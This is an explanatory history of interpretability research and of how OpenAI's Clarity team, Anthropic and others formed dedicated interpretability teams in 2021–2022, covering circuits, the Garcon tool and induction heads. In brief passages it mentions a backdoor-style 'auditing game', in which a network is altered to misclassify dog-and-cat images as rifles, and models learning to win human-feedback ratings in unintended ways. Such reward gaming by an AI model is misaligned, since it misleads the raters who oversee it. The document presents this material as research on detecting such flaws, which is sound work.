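# How AI labs and startups formed dedicated interpretability teams, 2021 to 2022

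## Interpretability research before 2021

Interpretability is research into how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Before 2021, university researchers did much of this work, alongside people at companies such as Google and OpenAI. In 2021 and 2022, several AI organisations, including the newly founded Anthropic, gave it dedicated staff, funding and a research agenda. The new teams worked mostly on language models, but much of their vocabulary and their main technical problem came from earlier work on image classifiers.

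### Weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. In many networks, a negative total then becomes zero. For example, a neuron with weights of 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 outputs 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the total is −2, so it outputs 0. This output, called the neuron's activation, becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same while the activations change with each new picture or sentence.

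Anyone with a copy of a network can print every weight and every activation for a given input, but the numbers come without labels. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah compared the weights to a compiled computer program, which no longer contains the names the programmer used, and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. A weight between two neurons is uninformative until someone works out what each neuron responds to, just as y = x + 5 is uninformative to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for.

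Testing the network on many inputs does not solve this problem, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of pixels or words, and any set of tests covers only a tiny part of them. According to Olah, researchers can cope by studying the network's behaviour near one particular input or by trying to read the weights, which are a finite description of what the network does on every input.

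### Two questions about one image classifier

Both approaches were applied to InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a network that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds, vehicles and musical instruments.

Feature attribution is the first approach. It scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, applied a method called LIME to Google's Inception network, citing the original GoogLeNet paper for it. The network had given one picture a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". LIME divides such a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the network's answer each time. It then fits a simple weighted sum, g, that imitates the network, f, by making this quantity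 small:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered picture, z′ is the list of patches still visible in it, and π(z) is larger for pictures closer to the original. The patches with the largest positive weights in g are the explanation. In this case, these patches showed that the fretboard had led the network to mistake an acoustic guitar for an electric one. Explaining one prediction took about ten minutes. Other methods work on single pixels. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) scored each pixel of a GoogLeNet input by adding up its influence on the answer as the picture goes from black to its full brightness.

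Explanations of individual predictions can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, using Inception's early layers and 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After the students saw LIME explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students learned something true about the classifier, though not how the network recognises snow. The sample was small, and the flaw was easy to see in a picture. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that an explanation that fits well around one photograph may not fit the next.

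Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the algorithms stored in a neural network's weights. Their work on the image classifier InceptionV1 began with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first article in the Circuits series from OpenAI's Clarity team. To learn how the network gets from pixels to "car", the team found a neuron in a middle layer that responds to cars and traced its inputs back to neurons in earlier layers. Evidence of windows raises its activation in the upper part of its field of view, and evidence of wheels raises it in the lower part. This explanation applies to every photograph and can be tested, because someone who understands the connections should be able to predict what happens when the weights change.

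Olah and colleagues wrote that they had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and had only begun to understand a single vision model. Attribution is clearly the better tool for a user who wants to know today whether a classifier is relying on snow. The reason to study neurons, despite the time it takes, is to learn what a network will do on inputs that nobody has tried.

According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, the highlighted images that attribution methods produce. Researchers were growing sceptical of saliency maps at the time. The term is now used more loosely. Some researchers reserve it for causal accounts of a network's internals, while others apply it to any look inside a model, or to the work of a particular community.

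### Features, circuits and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. The best-studied early example is a curve. InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. For instance, when they rotated a picture that activated one of the neurons, that neuron's activation faded and the neuron for the next angle became active. A feature can correspond to a single neuron or to a weighted combination of several, which researchers call a direction.

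A circuit is a small group of connected features or components that carry out an identifiable computation. The curve neurons receive input from simpler curve neurons in an earlier layer through 5 × 5 grids of weights. When two neurons are tuned to the same angle, the positive weights between them lie along an arc, so the later neuron responds most when short pieces of curve form a longer one. The team also set such weights by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones. This seems the most convincing of the seven arguments, since a wrong account would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

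Some neurons in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron that responds to five things connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues also noticed that the network formed a neuron specifically for cars, then spread the car feature in the next layer over neurons that mainly responded to dogs. They called this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear together and later layers can usually tell them apart.

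"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits," published in 2020 by Chris Olah's team at OpenAI, presented its broader claims as speculative. Many researchers at the time doubted that individual neurons meant anything. The team described its evidence that different networks learn the same features as anecdotal. It also had no solution for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, and they remained the main obstacle when the work moved to language models.

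### From images to text

As late as 2020, "machine learning" often meant work on images. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a count showing that over three times as many papers at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning referred to the leading computer vision conference as to any of the main language conferences. Then language models grew quickly in size and ability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, described a model with 175 billion parameters. Many researchers switched to language models, including the people behind the Circuits work in 2021.

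GPT-3 is a transformer, the network design behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. Attention layers, whose heads move information between positions in the text, then alternate with layers of ordinary neurons, which process each position separately. Every layer adds its result to a running total, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final total. GPT-3 has 96 attention layers with 96 heads in each, or 9,216 heads.

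In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out in detail what some attention heads do in very small transformers. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Dursley" also holds information about "Mr". At the later "Mr", a head in the second layer matches that information and raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token. The Anthropic team called the second-layer head an induction head. It also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help.

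Researchers test which parts of a model matter by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the network's activity and seeing how its behaviour changes. The simplest version sets an attention head's output to zero. Elhage and colleagues used a more selective version on a two-layer model. They held fixed where each head attended and removed only the information that one head had passed through another. The model's predictions became only slightly worse, so they concentrated on what the heads contributed individually.

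Much of the earlier work on images relied on feature visualization, which produces a picture of what a neuron detects. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) traces it to experiments at Google in 2015 that became known as DeepDream. The method starts from an image, often random noise, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels slightly to increase the neuron's activation. It doesn't carry over directly to text, because a pixel can change gradually from green to red but no series of words leads gradually from "green" to "red".

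Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to get around the problem on BERT, a transformer that Google had released in 2018. They let the input at each position be a blend of many tokens, adjusted the blend to raise a neuron's activation, and gradually forced it towards a single token. This sometimes worked, but the result often activated the neuron less than the ordinary sentence they had started from. In one run, "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but the procedure gave it a very low weight early on, could not recover it, and ended up choosing among the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles". Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but much less to the words that BERT represents as similar, so the procedure had no gradient to follow towards "for". A later attempt, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023),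 concluded that single neurons in BERT do not represent clear-cut units such as words. If that is right, a better search procedure would not have made the method work.

The design of transformers was a further obstacle. Image classifiers like InceptionV1 have no equivalent of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a picture of what a neuron detects does not show that movement. Elhage and colleagues therefore wrote that the circuits approach needed significant rethinking for language models. They began with transformers of at most two layers that had attention heads but no layers of ordinary neurons. They left out the neurons, which account for about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, partly because they had made so little progress in understanding them. Even the one-layer models were hard to understand in full. With a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens,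 a table of how one head's attention to each token affects each possible next token has some 2.5 billion entries, which are easy to interpret individually but too many for anyone to hold in mind.

Language researchers had been looking inside models for years by 2021, using their own methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first focused studies to 2016 or earlier and the field's own workshop, BlackboxNLP, to 2018. One common tool was the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether a given concept can be read from them. Bäuerle and Wexler trained linear probes to separate BERT's activations for "he" from those for "she". They then shifted a pronoun's activations along the direction a probe had found and reconstructed a sentence from the result. In one case "her" elsewhere in the sentence became "his", although they had not changed that word's activations.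 They could not reproduce such effects reliably. Probes also have more general weaknesses. In some badly controlled experiments, they appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and a concept that a probe can read may still play no part in the model's output.

The newcomers from image research and AI safety had little contact with the researchers already studying language models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later clash in which language researchers accused the mechanistic camp of rediscovering known methods, and the mechanistic camp replied that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight. Both sides had a point, since attention maps, probes and the study of single neurons were all in use on language models before 2021, but trying to derive a small transformer's behaviour step by step from its weights was more ambitious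 than most of that earlier work.

### The organisations and a timeline

OpenAI, in San Francisco, built GPT-3 and hosted the Circuits project. Anthropic, also in San Francisco, is an AI company that former OpenAI employees, including Olah, founded in 2021. DeepMind is a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 but kept separate from its own research groups until 2023. Those groups included PAIR (People + AI Research), where Wexler worked and which emphasized tools for people who build and use AI systems. Redwood Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers or users intend. Conjecture is a London startup that also works on alignment.

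- **December 2020:** OpenAI announces that its head of research, Dario Amodei, is leaving, and that several colleagues plan to join him in a new project.
- **April 2021:** The last of the Circuits articles appear.
- **May 2021:** Anthropic announces its founding, with Amodei as chief executive.
- **July 2021:** Distill, the online journal that carried the Circuits articles, stops publishing.
- **December 2021:** Anthropic publishes its framework for reverse-engineering small transformers.
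- **March 2022:** Anthropic follows with a study of induction heads in larger models.
- **April 2022:** Conjecture announces its launch.
- **November 2022:** Researchers at Redwood publish a circuit from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.
- **January 2023:** Researchers at DeepMind release Tracr, a tool that turns a short, known program into the weights of a transformer, so that interpretability methods have something with a right answer to practise on.

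## What counts as a dedicated interpretability team

A dedicated interpretability team is a group with named staff, its own agenda, and resources meant to outlast a single project. AI companies use the word "team" loosely, and an article with six authors may come from a standing group or from six people who worked together for a month. Five tests help to tell which:

- Named staff: particular people have interpretability as their main job.
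- An agenda: the group chooses its own questions about how networks work.
- Lasting resources: the organisation means to go on paying after the next paper comes out.
- Tools: the group builds software for its own research.
- A recognised place: the group has a name, a lead and a position in the organisation's structure.

A dedicated interpretability team needs staff, an agenda and lasting resources. If interpretability is nobody's main job, the work stops whenever something else becomes urgent, and a group without an agenda just explains models when colleagues ask. Tools and a recognised place in the organisation are evidence of a dedicated team, but neither is necessary or sufficient. A group can do good research with borrowed software, and a lone researcher can write a popular library. A startup of ten people may have no formal structure, while a large company can announce a team but assign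 hardly anyone to it.

Lasting resources are the hardest criterion to check from outside, because budgets are rarely public and the criterion depends on whether the organisation intended the resources to last. A team that closed after two years may well have met it.

One person's project usually fails the resources condition because it ends when that person changes jobs. A project inside a wider safety team may have people and money, but the head of the wider team can reassign both. University labs are harder to exclude because some would probably meet all three necessary conditions. A professor can study neural networks for decades with students, grants and software. But most of a lab's members leave when they finish their degrees, the professor sets the agenda, and a lab's existence is no evidence that AI companies regard interpretability as part of their own work.

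Groups that build explanation tools for users can have their own staff, money and name, and differ from a dedicated interpretability team only in their agenda. Olah and colleagues described the difference as one of standards. Researchers with a background in human-computer interaction often judge an interpretability method by a user study, as in the LIME experiment with huskies. Olah's group wanted to study a network as a biologist studies an organism, and to make falsifiable claims about it. A method can meet either standard without meeting the other.

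### OpenAI's Clarity team

The early team that is hardest to classify is Clarity, which Olah led at OpenAI until December 2020. If it meets the conditions, the teams formed in 2021 were not the first dedicated interpretability teams.

The research began almost as a one-person project. In 2018, Olah started trying to explain neurons in terms of their weights and wrote several tools to help. Gabriel Goh extended this work and found the first pattern that recurred across circuits. Nick Cammarata then traced much larger circuits and studied the curve neurons in detail, while Ludwig Schubert analysed another family of neurons. Michael Petrov and Shan Carter built software with them. These six people wrote "Zoom In" and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), and they are also the listed contributors to OpenAI's *Microscope*, a website for browsing the neurons of image classifiers.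 The same names on three projects, with a clear division of labour, are good evidence of a staff, although author lists are not staff lists and some of the six may have had other duties.

By April 2019 the team also had a place in OpenAI's structure. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety there, showed part of that structure in a talk that month, *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019). He listed three branches, for capability, safety and policy, and divided safety into four subteams. Reflection worked on learning from human judgements, Foresight on how networks change as they grow, and Robustness on failures such as bad behaviour on unusual inputs. Clarity's task was to "interpret the thoughts of neural networks". At first the team would only look at these thoughts, but later it might train bad ones away or remove them directly.

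Irving also hoped to use Clarity's results in his own research on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue and a human picks the winner. If one system accused the other of arguing in bad faith, the human would have no way to check. Irving wanted the accuser to be able to point to the malicious thought inside its opponent, which would require interpretability tools, though he said the details were unclear. So Clarity was a separate subteam within a wider safety group, and the others in the group hoped to build on its work.

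The start of OpenAI's interpretability team is harder to date. *Who is Chris Olah* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says Olah led the team from 2018. The research certainly began then, but OpenAI may have formed the team at any time between 2018 and Irving's talk.

In November 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an interpretation based on long exchanges with Olah, who called it pretty accurate. One of Clarity's main aims at the time was to audit networks systematically, so that finding a flaw would not depend on luck. The team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then has to work out what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's errors. The team was also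 working on "model diffing", a systematic way to compare the concepts used by two networks, or by one network at two stages of training.

None of this was done for OpenAI's product teams, and little of it appeared in the team's best-known publications, the Circuits articles, which explain how parts of a vision model work. Olah hoped that small, well-tested findings would eventually add up to a method for auditing whole models.

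Microscope, released in April 2020 (InfoQ, 2020), is the clearest example of the team's own tools. It showed every significant neuron in eight vision models (OpenAI also gave the number as nine), with a picture of what activates each neuron most and a permanent link to it. Anyone could therefore check a claim about a particular neuron, such as the one for cars, by following the links to it and its inputs. Producing the images for a set of networks could take hundreds of GPU hours, but looking one up took seconds instead of minutes. The team said this speed had been essential for finding unexpected features, such as the neurons described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, which respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and coarse detail on the other. The images came from Lucid, an open-source library the team helped maintain.

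### The three claims of "Zoom In"

The Circuits series ran to nine articles. "Zoom In", which opened it on 10 March 2020, made three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. The team called this universality.

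A direction in one layer can be written as f = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ, where a₁ to aₙ are the neurons' activations and the weights w₁ to wₙ set how much each activation counts towards the feature. A single neuron is the case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Olah and colleagues modelled the list on three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann published about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two, that cells are the units of living things and that each cell is also a distinct entity. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The team thought a strong claim was worth stating even at the risk of being wrong.

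Universality had the weakest support. The team had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four vision models (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet), and some low-level features also formed in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. Earlier researchers had found neurons in different networks whose activations rose and fell together, but such neurons can still detect different things. For example, a neuron for fur and a neuron for a dog's body would often fire on the same pictures. To establish universality, researchers would have to identify the same features across several layers of several networks, and then show that the same weights connect them.

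Universality matters a good deal for staffing. If it holds, researchers can compile a kind of periodic table of features and apply it to each new model. If it mostly fails, they have to choose a few important models and, as the team put it, hope these stop changing every year. A lab that regularly releases new models would need people to start again each time. The team did not think this failure would be fatal to the study of circuits, though the approach makes little sense without meaningful features and circuits.

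### Ten neurons in one layer

The team chose curve detectors as a test case because they fall between features almost everyone accepted, such as edges, and features many researchers doubted, such as ears or faces. InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers. *Curve Detectors* focuses on ten in the third of these layers, especially neuron 379.

This neuron's average value across the dataset is about −200 before negative values are set to zero, so it fires in only 11% of cases. To see what it fires for, Cammarata took more than 800 images from all levels of activation and sorted them by hand, without seeing the activations, into four categories: curves at the neuron's preferred angle, imperfect curves, no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The categories separated cleanly. Images that strongly activated the neuron contained curves at its preferred angle, and images with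 the most negative values contained curves more than 45 degrees off.

Strong activations are so rare that most of the images labelled as curves lay in the range where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. The team argued that counting images was the wrong measure, because a barely active neuron has little effect on later layers. Instead, they multiplied each level of activation by its probability to estimate how much it contributed to the neuron's average output. For example, if a neuron outputs 10 for each of nine images and 200 for a tenth, the tenth image supplies 200 of the total of 290, or 69%.

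By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and had some evidence for this. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. When the team traced which earlier neurons had contributed to the activation, they found subtle curves in many images labelled as something else. But the labels came from one person, an author of the article, and the 55% figure alone would not convince a sceptic.

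Artificial images gave stronger evidence. The team drew curves of every angle and a range of radii, and the best of them raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp corners activated the neuron less, and its activation rose as the team rounded them off. The team also found a weakness in these tests, since barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

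The weights explain how the neuron becomes so selective. The simpler curve detectors in the layer before also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, a flaw the team called an echo. A neuron in the later layer receives positive weights from earlier detectors with its own orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. An upside-down curve should therefore excite it slightly, through the echo, and inhibit it much more. The ten later neurons have no echoes. The team published its comparison with the hand-built copy, over a range of radii and angles, in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021).

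The team noticed two large gaps and some smaller ones in the angles the ten neurons cover, and attributed them partly to other neurons that detect curves at two angles at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later identified curve features that fill gaps between the neurons. This fits the claim that features are directions, but it also shows that a careful inventory of single neurons had missed some features in the best-studied family.

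The team had expected to understand the curve neurons in a week, but several researchers spent months on them. They planned three articles about these ten neurons, in a 2014 image classifier that has around 10,000. Another article in the series gave an overview of the first 1,056. This is indirect evidence about resources, but it is the best available, and it suggests that the company was funding a research programme rather than a single paper.

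### What was new in 2021

Clarity was a dedicated interpretability team at least two years before Anthropic announced its founding. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI while the team was there, has described Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding neural networks. Amodei acknowledges that his experience at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influences his view of the history, but the published record supports him on this point.

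It is a separate question whether Clarity could survive a change of leader. At least four of the nine Circuits articles came out after Olah left, beginning no later than "Curve Circuits" on 30 January 2021. They are weak evidence that the team continued, because the researchers had finished much of the work on curves before they divided it into separate articles.

Several organisations set up dedicated interpretability teams at about the same time in 2021 and 2022, so the field no longer depended so heavily on one group at one company. Anthropic had interpretability researchers among its founders, whereas OpenAI had added its Clarity team to an existing lab. The new teams also studied the kind of network that the leading labs were training. Clarity's members had studied how an image classifier detects curves while their colleagues at OpenAI built GPT-3.

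## Anthropic, founded with interpretability researchers from OpenAI

Anthropic took on Chris Olah, who had led OpenAI's Clarity team, and continued the team's research programme, but most of the team did not come with him. According to 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a podcast interview from mid-2021, he left OpenAI "along with some colleagues". Author lists suggest that these colleagues mostly came from the groups that trained language models rather than from Clarity.

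### Who moved

When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round on 28 May, it named seven subjects its team had previously researched. Two were interpretability projects from OpenAI, "Circuit-Based Interpretability" and "Multimodal Neurons". The company also planned to develop techniques and tools to make large models more interpretable, and to work on their reliability and the use of human feedback.

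The multimodal neurons were in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. Its early layers looked much like those of other vision models, but some neurons in its later layers responded to the same idea in several forms. One responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Another responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to his written name. Olah told 80,000 Hours that researchers had previously seen such neurons only in humans.

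Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata, Chelsea Voss, Shan Carter, Michael Petrov, Ludwig Schubert, Alec Radford and Olah wrote the article on these neurons, which came out in March 2021. Anthropic's first interpretability paper, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", followed in December 2021 with 25 authors. Olah was the only one of them who had co-written the neurons article or "Zoom In", which had six authors. Eight of the 25, including Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan, had co-written OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

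The paper's author list seems to cover nearly the whole company. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda calls the paper a team effort by everyone at Anthropic, especially Olah, Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson. The same 25 names appear on a description of the company's software released on the day the paper came out, although one person wrote parts of it in the first person singular. Anyone missing from the list was therefore probably not at Anthropic at the end of 2021.

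Cammarata and Goh co-wrote a 2023 OpenAI paper that used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. Carter had joined Anthropic by October 2023, when its paper *Towards Monosemanticity* listed him as an author. By November 2026 Cammarata was at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

| People | Earlier work | What happened next |
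|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | Led Clarity at OpenAI | Moved to Anthropic at its founding |
| Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh | Clarity | Stayed at OpenAI; Cammarata later joined Goodfire |
| Shan Carter | Clarity | Joined Anthropic later, by 2023 |
| Michael Petrov, Ludwig Schubert | Clarity | Not among the authors of Anthropic's 2021 papers |
| Tom Henighan, Ben Mann | GPT-3 | Moved to Anthropic and built infrastructure for its first interpretability paper |
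| Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda, Catherine Olsson | Not among the authors of "Zoom In" or the multimodal neurons article | New to the work; core researchers on Anthropic's first interpretability paper |
| Dan Mossing, Jeff Wu | Authors of OpenAI's 2023 paper on explaining neurons | Joined Anthropic later, by 2026 |

Anthropic's account of its past research was accurate about Olah but gave the team too much credit, since most of the people who had done the interpretability work still worked elsewhere. Olah started again in 2021 with new researchers, so Anthropic did not absorb an existing team. Nanda, for instance, came to Anthropic after a series of research internships and did not stay long. The podcast AXRP (2023) reported that by February 2023 he had left and was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team.

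### The plan for one integrated team

In mid-2021 Anthropic's entire staff was 17 people in San Francisco, with no office. The company had grown to around 40 people by April 2022, when it announced its second funding round. The best clue to the size of the interpretability group is the contributor notes on the December 2021 paper, which list three core researchers and four core infrastructure contributors. Elhage is in both groups, so the total is seven people including Olah. Some of them surely had other duties, but seven is a large share of a company that size.

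Olah told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic was "making a big bet on interpretability", which he considered unusual. He also thought it unusual for one closely integrated team to work on interpretability, scaling, human feedback and the effects of AI on society.

Scaling here meant both training bigger models and predicting how models change as they grow. A scaling law is an equation of the form y = axᵏ. If x is a model's size and y is its average error in predicting text, k is negative, so the error falls smoothly as the model grows. But performance on a particular task can improve abruptly. A small model may be unable to do arithmetic, while a somewhat larger one can. Olah's group suspected that a new circuit forms at that point. To find out, the people who measured such jumps would need to work with the people who could look for the circuit.

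Training on human feedback raised a similar problem, because a model may learn what the raters wanted or learn to get high ratings in ways they did not intend. Anthropic wanted to know how the outcome depends on the size of the model and the amount of feedback, so that it could draw conclusions about models not yet built. Olah gave no comparable example for societal impacts, where it was less clear how interpretability would contribute.

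The plan also had a practical basis. The largest models were too unwieldy for ordinary research software, and most of the people who knew how to handle them were those who had trained them.

This explains the jobs that Anthropic was most anxious to fill in mid-2021. None of the three was for an interpretability researcher:

- An infrastructure engineer would keep the company's computing cluster running. Researchers were doing this themselves, and Olah described them as experts in a different topic "playing at knowing what they're doing".
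- A systems researcher would work out how to divide a very large model among many processors, and how those processors should exchange data.
- A security specialist, whom Olah called absolutely essential.

The cluster cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Olah thought a good person in either engineering job could make it at least 10% more reliable or efficient, which would be worth millions. Because these were vacancies, they show the company's priorities, not whom it hired first. They suggest that engineering was the scarce resource. Clarity's work on InceptionV1 had not needed this kind of engineering.

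### Garcon

The team's main software, described in *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), shows what the integration meant in daily work. It is a tool for looking inside models too big for a single computer. A researcher can load a small model into an interactive notebook and add a few lines of code, known as hooks, to read its activations. A large model is spread over many processors, often in several machines, so there is no obvious way to do the same.

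Garcon runs the model on a server and lets the researcher connect to it from a notebook. To start a server, the researcher needs only a name for it and the location of the stored model. Garcon works out the number of processors and the other settings. Each processor runs its own process, and all the processes carry out every request in step.

The model contains named "probe points". A researcher attaches a short function to one of them and runs some text through the model. The function receives the activations at that point and can save them or change them before the calculation continues. Ablating a single neuron takes about five lines of code.

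The functions run on the server, next to the model, which saves time. For example, finding the pieces of text that activate each neuron most can mean running millions of examples through the model. Sending every activation back to the researcher would make the job orders of magnitude slower, so the function keeps a running list of the ten highest activations for each neuron and returns only that list.

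Garcon was about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing software for training models. By December 2021 the team used it for essentially all its interpretability work. They used it even on models small enough not to need it, because a server that was already running saved them the time it takes to load a model. Other teams at Anthropic occasionally used it to check their models.

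Garcon gave researchers much more freedom than OpenAI's public Microscope website, but it worked only on Anthropic's models and only Anthropic's staff could use it. Elhage and colleagues published the design and invited other labs to get in touch if they wanted to build something similar. They did not release the code, which they said was closely tied to the company's infrastructure.

### The mathematical framework

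"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", published in December 2021, is the first evidence of what the new team could do. Elhage, Nanda and Olsson had to write down a transformer in a form a person could read. They started with the simplest case and added one layer at a time.

A transformer with no attention layers predicts the next token in two steps. A table of weights, E, turns the current token into a list of numbers, and a second table, U, turns that list into a score for every possible next token, with higher scores meaning higher probability. Since the prediction depends only on the current token, the model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

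Adding one attention layer adds one term for each head. The paper uses tensor notation, but the result amounts to this:

scores at position i = U E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · U Oₕ E tⱼ

Here tᵢ is the token at position i, and Aₕ(i, j) is the share of head h's attention at position i that goes to position j. Oₕ is a table of weights that determines what the head passes on from position j. The first term is the model without attention. Each other term is a separate path from an earlier token to the prediction. Because the paths add up, a researcher can study them one by one.

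Each head therefore does two separable jobs. One set of weights determines which tokens it attends to, and another determines how those tokens affect the prediction. Elhage and colleagues could multiply out both sets and read them as tables of ordinary tokens. A typical entry involves three tokens. In "keep … in mind", for example, the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the score of "mind".

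Reading the weights this way also revealed a mistake that the model was bound to make. The strength of a pattern like "keep … in mind" is the product of two numbers, one for the pair "keep" and "in" and one for the pair "keep" and "mind". If the same head also learns "keep … at bay", all four numbers are high, so the head must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The team often found such errors. They are trivial in themselves, but the team could explain them from the weights, which would have been hard to do from the model's output alone.

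Most heads in the one-layer model copied, meaning that when they attended to a token, they made that token more likely to come next. The team used eigenvalues to count these heads. If a table of weights M multiplies some combination of tokens v by a number λ, so that Mv = λv, then λ is an eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means roughly that those tokens raise their own scores. A random table would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were significantly copying, which agreed with what the team saw when they read the tables. The test is imperfect, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens the head attends to.

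Induction heads appeared only in models with two layers. In the two-layer model the team studied in detail, several induction heads worked with the same first-layer head. The team thought that induction heads match identical tokens and then copy the token that came next. If so, both properties should appear as positive eigenvalues, in two different matrices, and all the induction heads scored near the top on both. The researchers had first noticed these heads by their strong interaction with the first layer, so they considered whether the test was circular. They concluded that it was not, because a strong interaction could also have been negative.

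The team later found that a bug in its software had distorted the diagram showing which heads interacted, and published a corrected version. The test on repeated random tokens did not rely on that diagram and is probably the more persuasive evidence.

The results covered only toy models, but they were good for a group about a year old whose core researchers were new to the subject.

### Induction heads in larger models

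Elhage and colleagues ended the paper by writing that large models also form many induction heads, which appeared to be central to in-context learning in language models of every size. In-context learning is a model's ability to predict better as it processes more of a text, without any change to its weights.

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues published the evidence in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They studied 34 transformers, from one-layer toy models to a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicted the 500th token of a text with how well it predicted the 50th. A model that uses the earlier text well should predict the 500th token better.

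In every model with more than one layer, this measure improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads in the usual way, showed no jump. A coincidence in timing is weak evidence, so the team also tried to change the timing by altering the transformer's design to make induction heads easier to form, even with a single layer. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and in two-layer models it came earlier.

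In a more direct test, called ablation, the team removed attention heads from small models one at a time and measured in-context learning again. In models with only attention layers, removing induction heads caused most of the decline. In models that also had ordinary neurons, induction heads clearly contributed to in-context learning, but it was less certain that they accounted for most of it.

The team did not run these ablations on its largest models. Its evidence for those models was the matching timing, the similarity to small models, and some examples. One head in the 40-layer model worked across languages. When the model read the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attended to the word in the earlier version that corresponded to the next word in the translation. This is more flexible than literal copying and suggests how a simple mechanism could support more general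 abilities, but it does not show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

For large models, the argument remained correlational, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged. Many things change in a model during that short period of training. Perhaps heads in different layers become able to work together more generally, and induction heads are just the easiest result to recognise. A month later, Anthropic told investors and the public that it had "begun to understand the source of pattern-matching behavior in large language models", which was a fair description of its progress.

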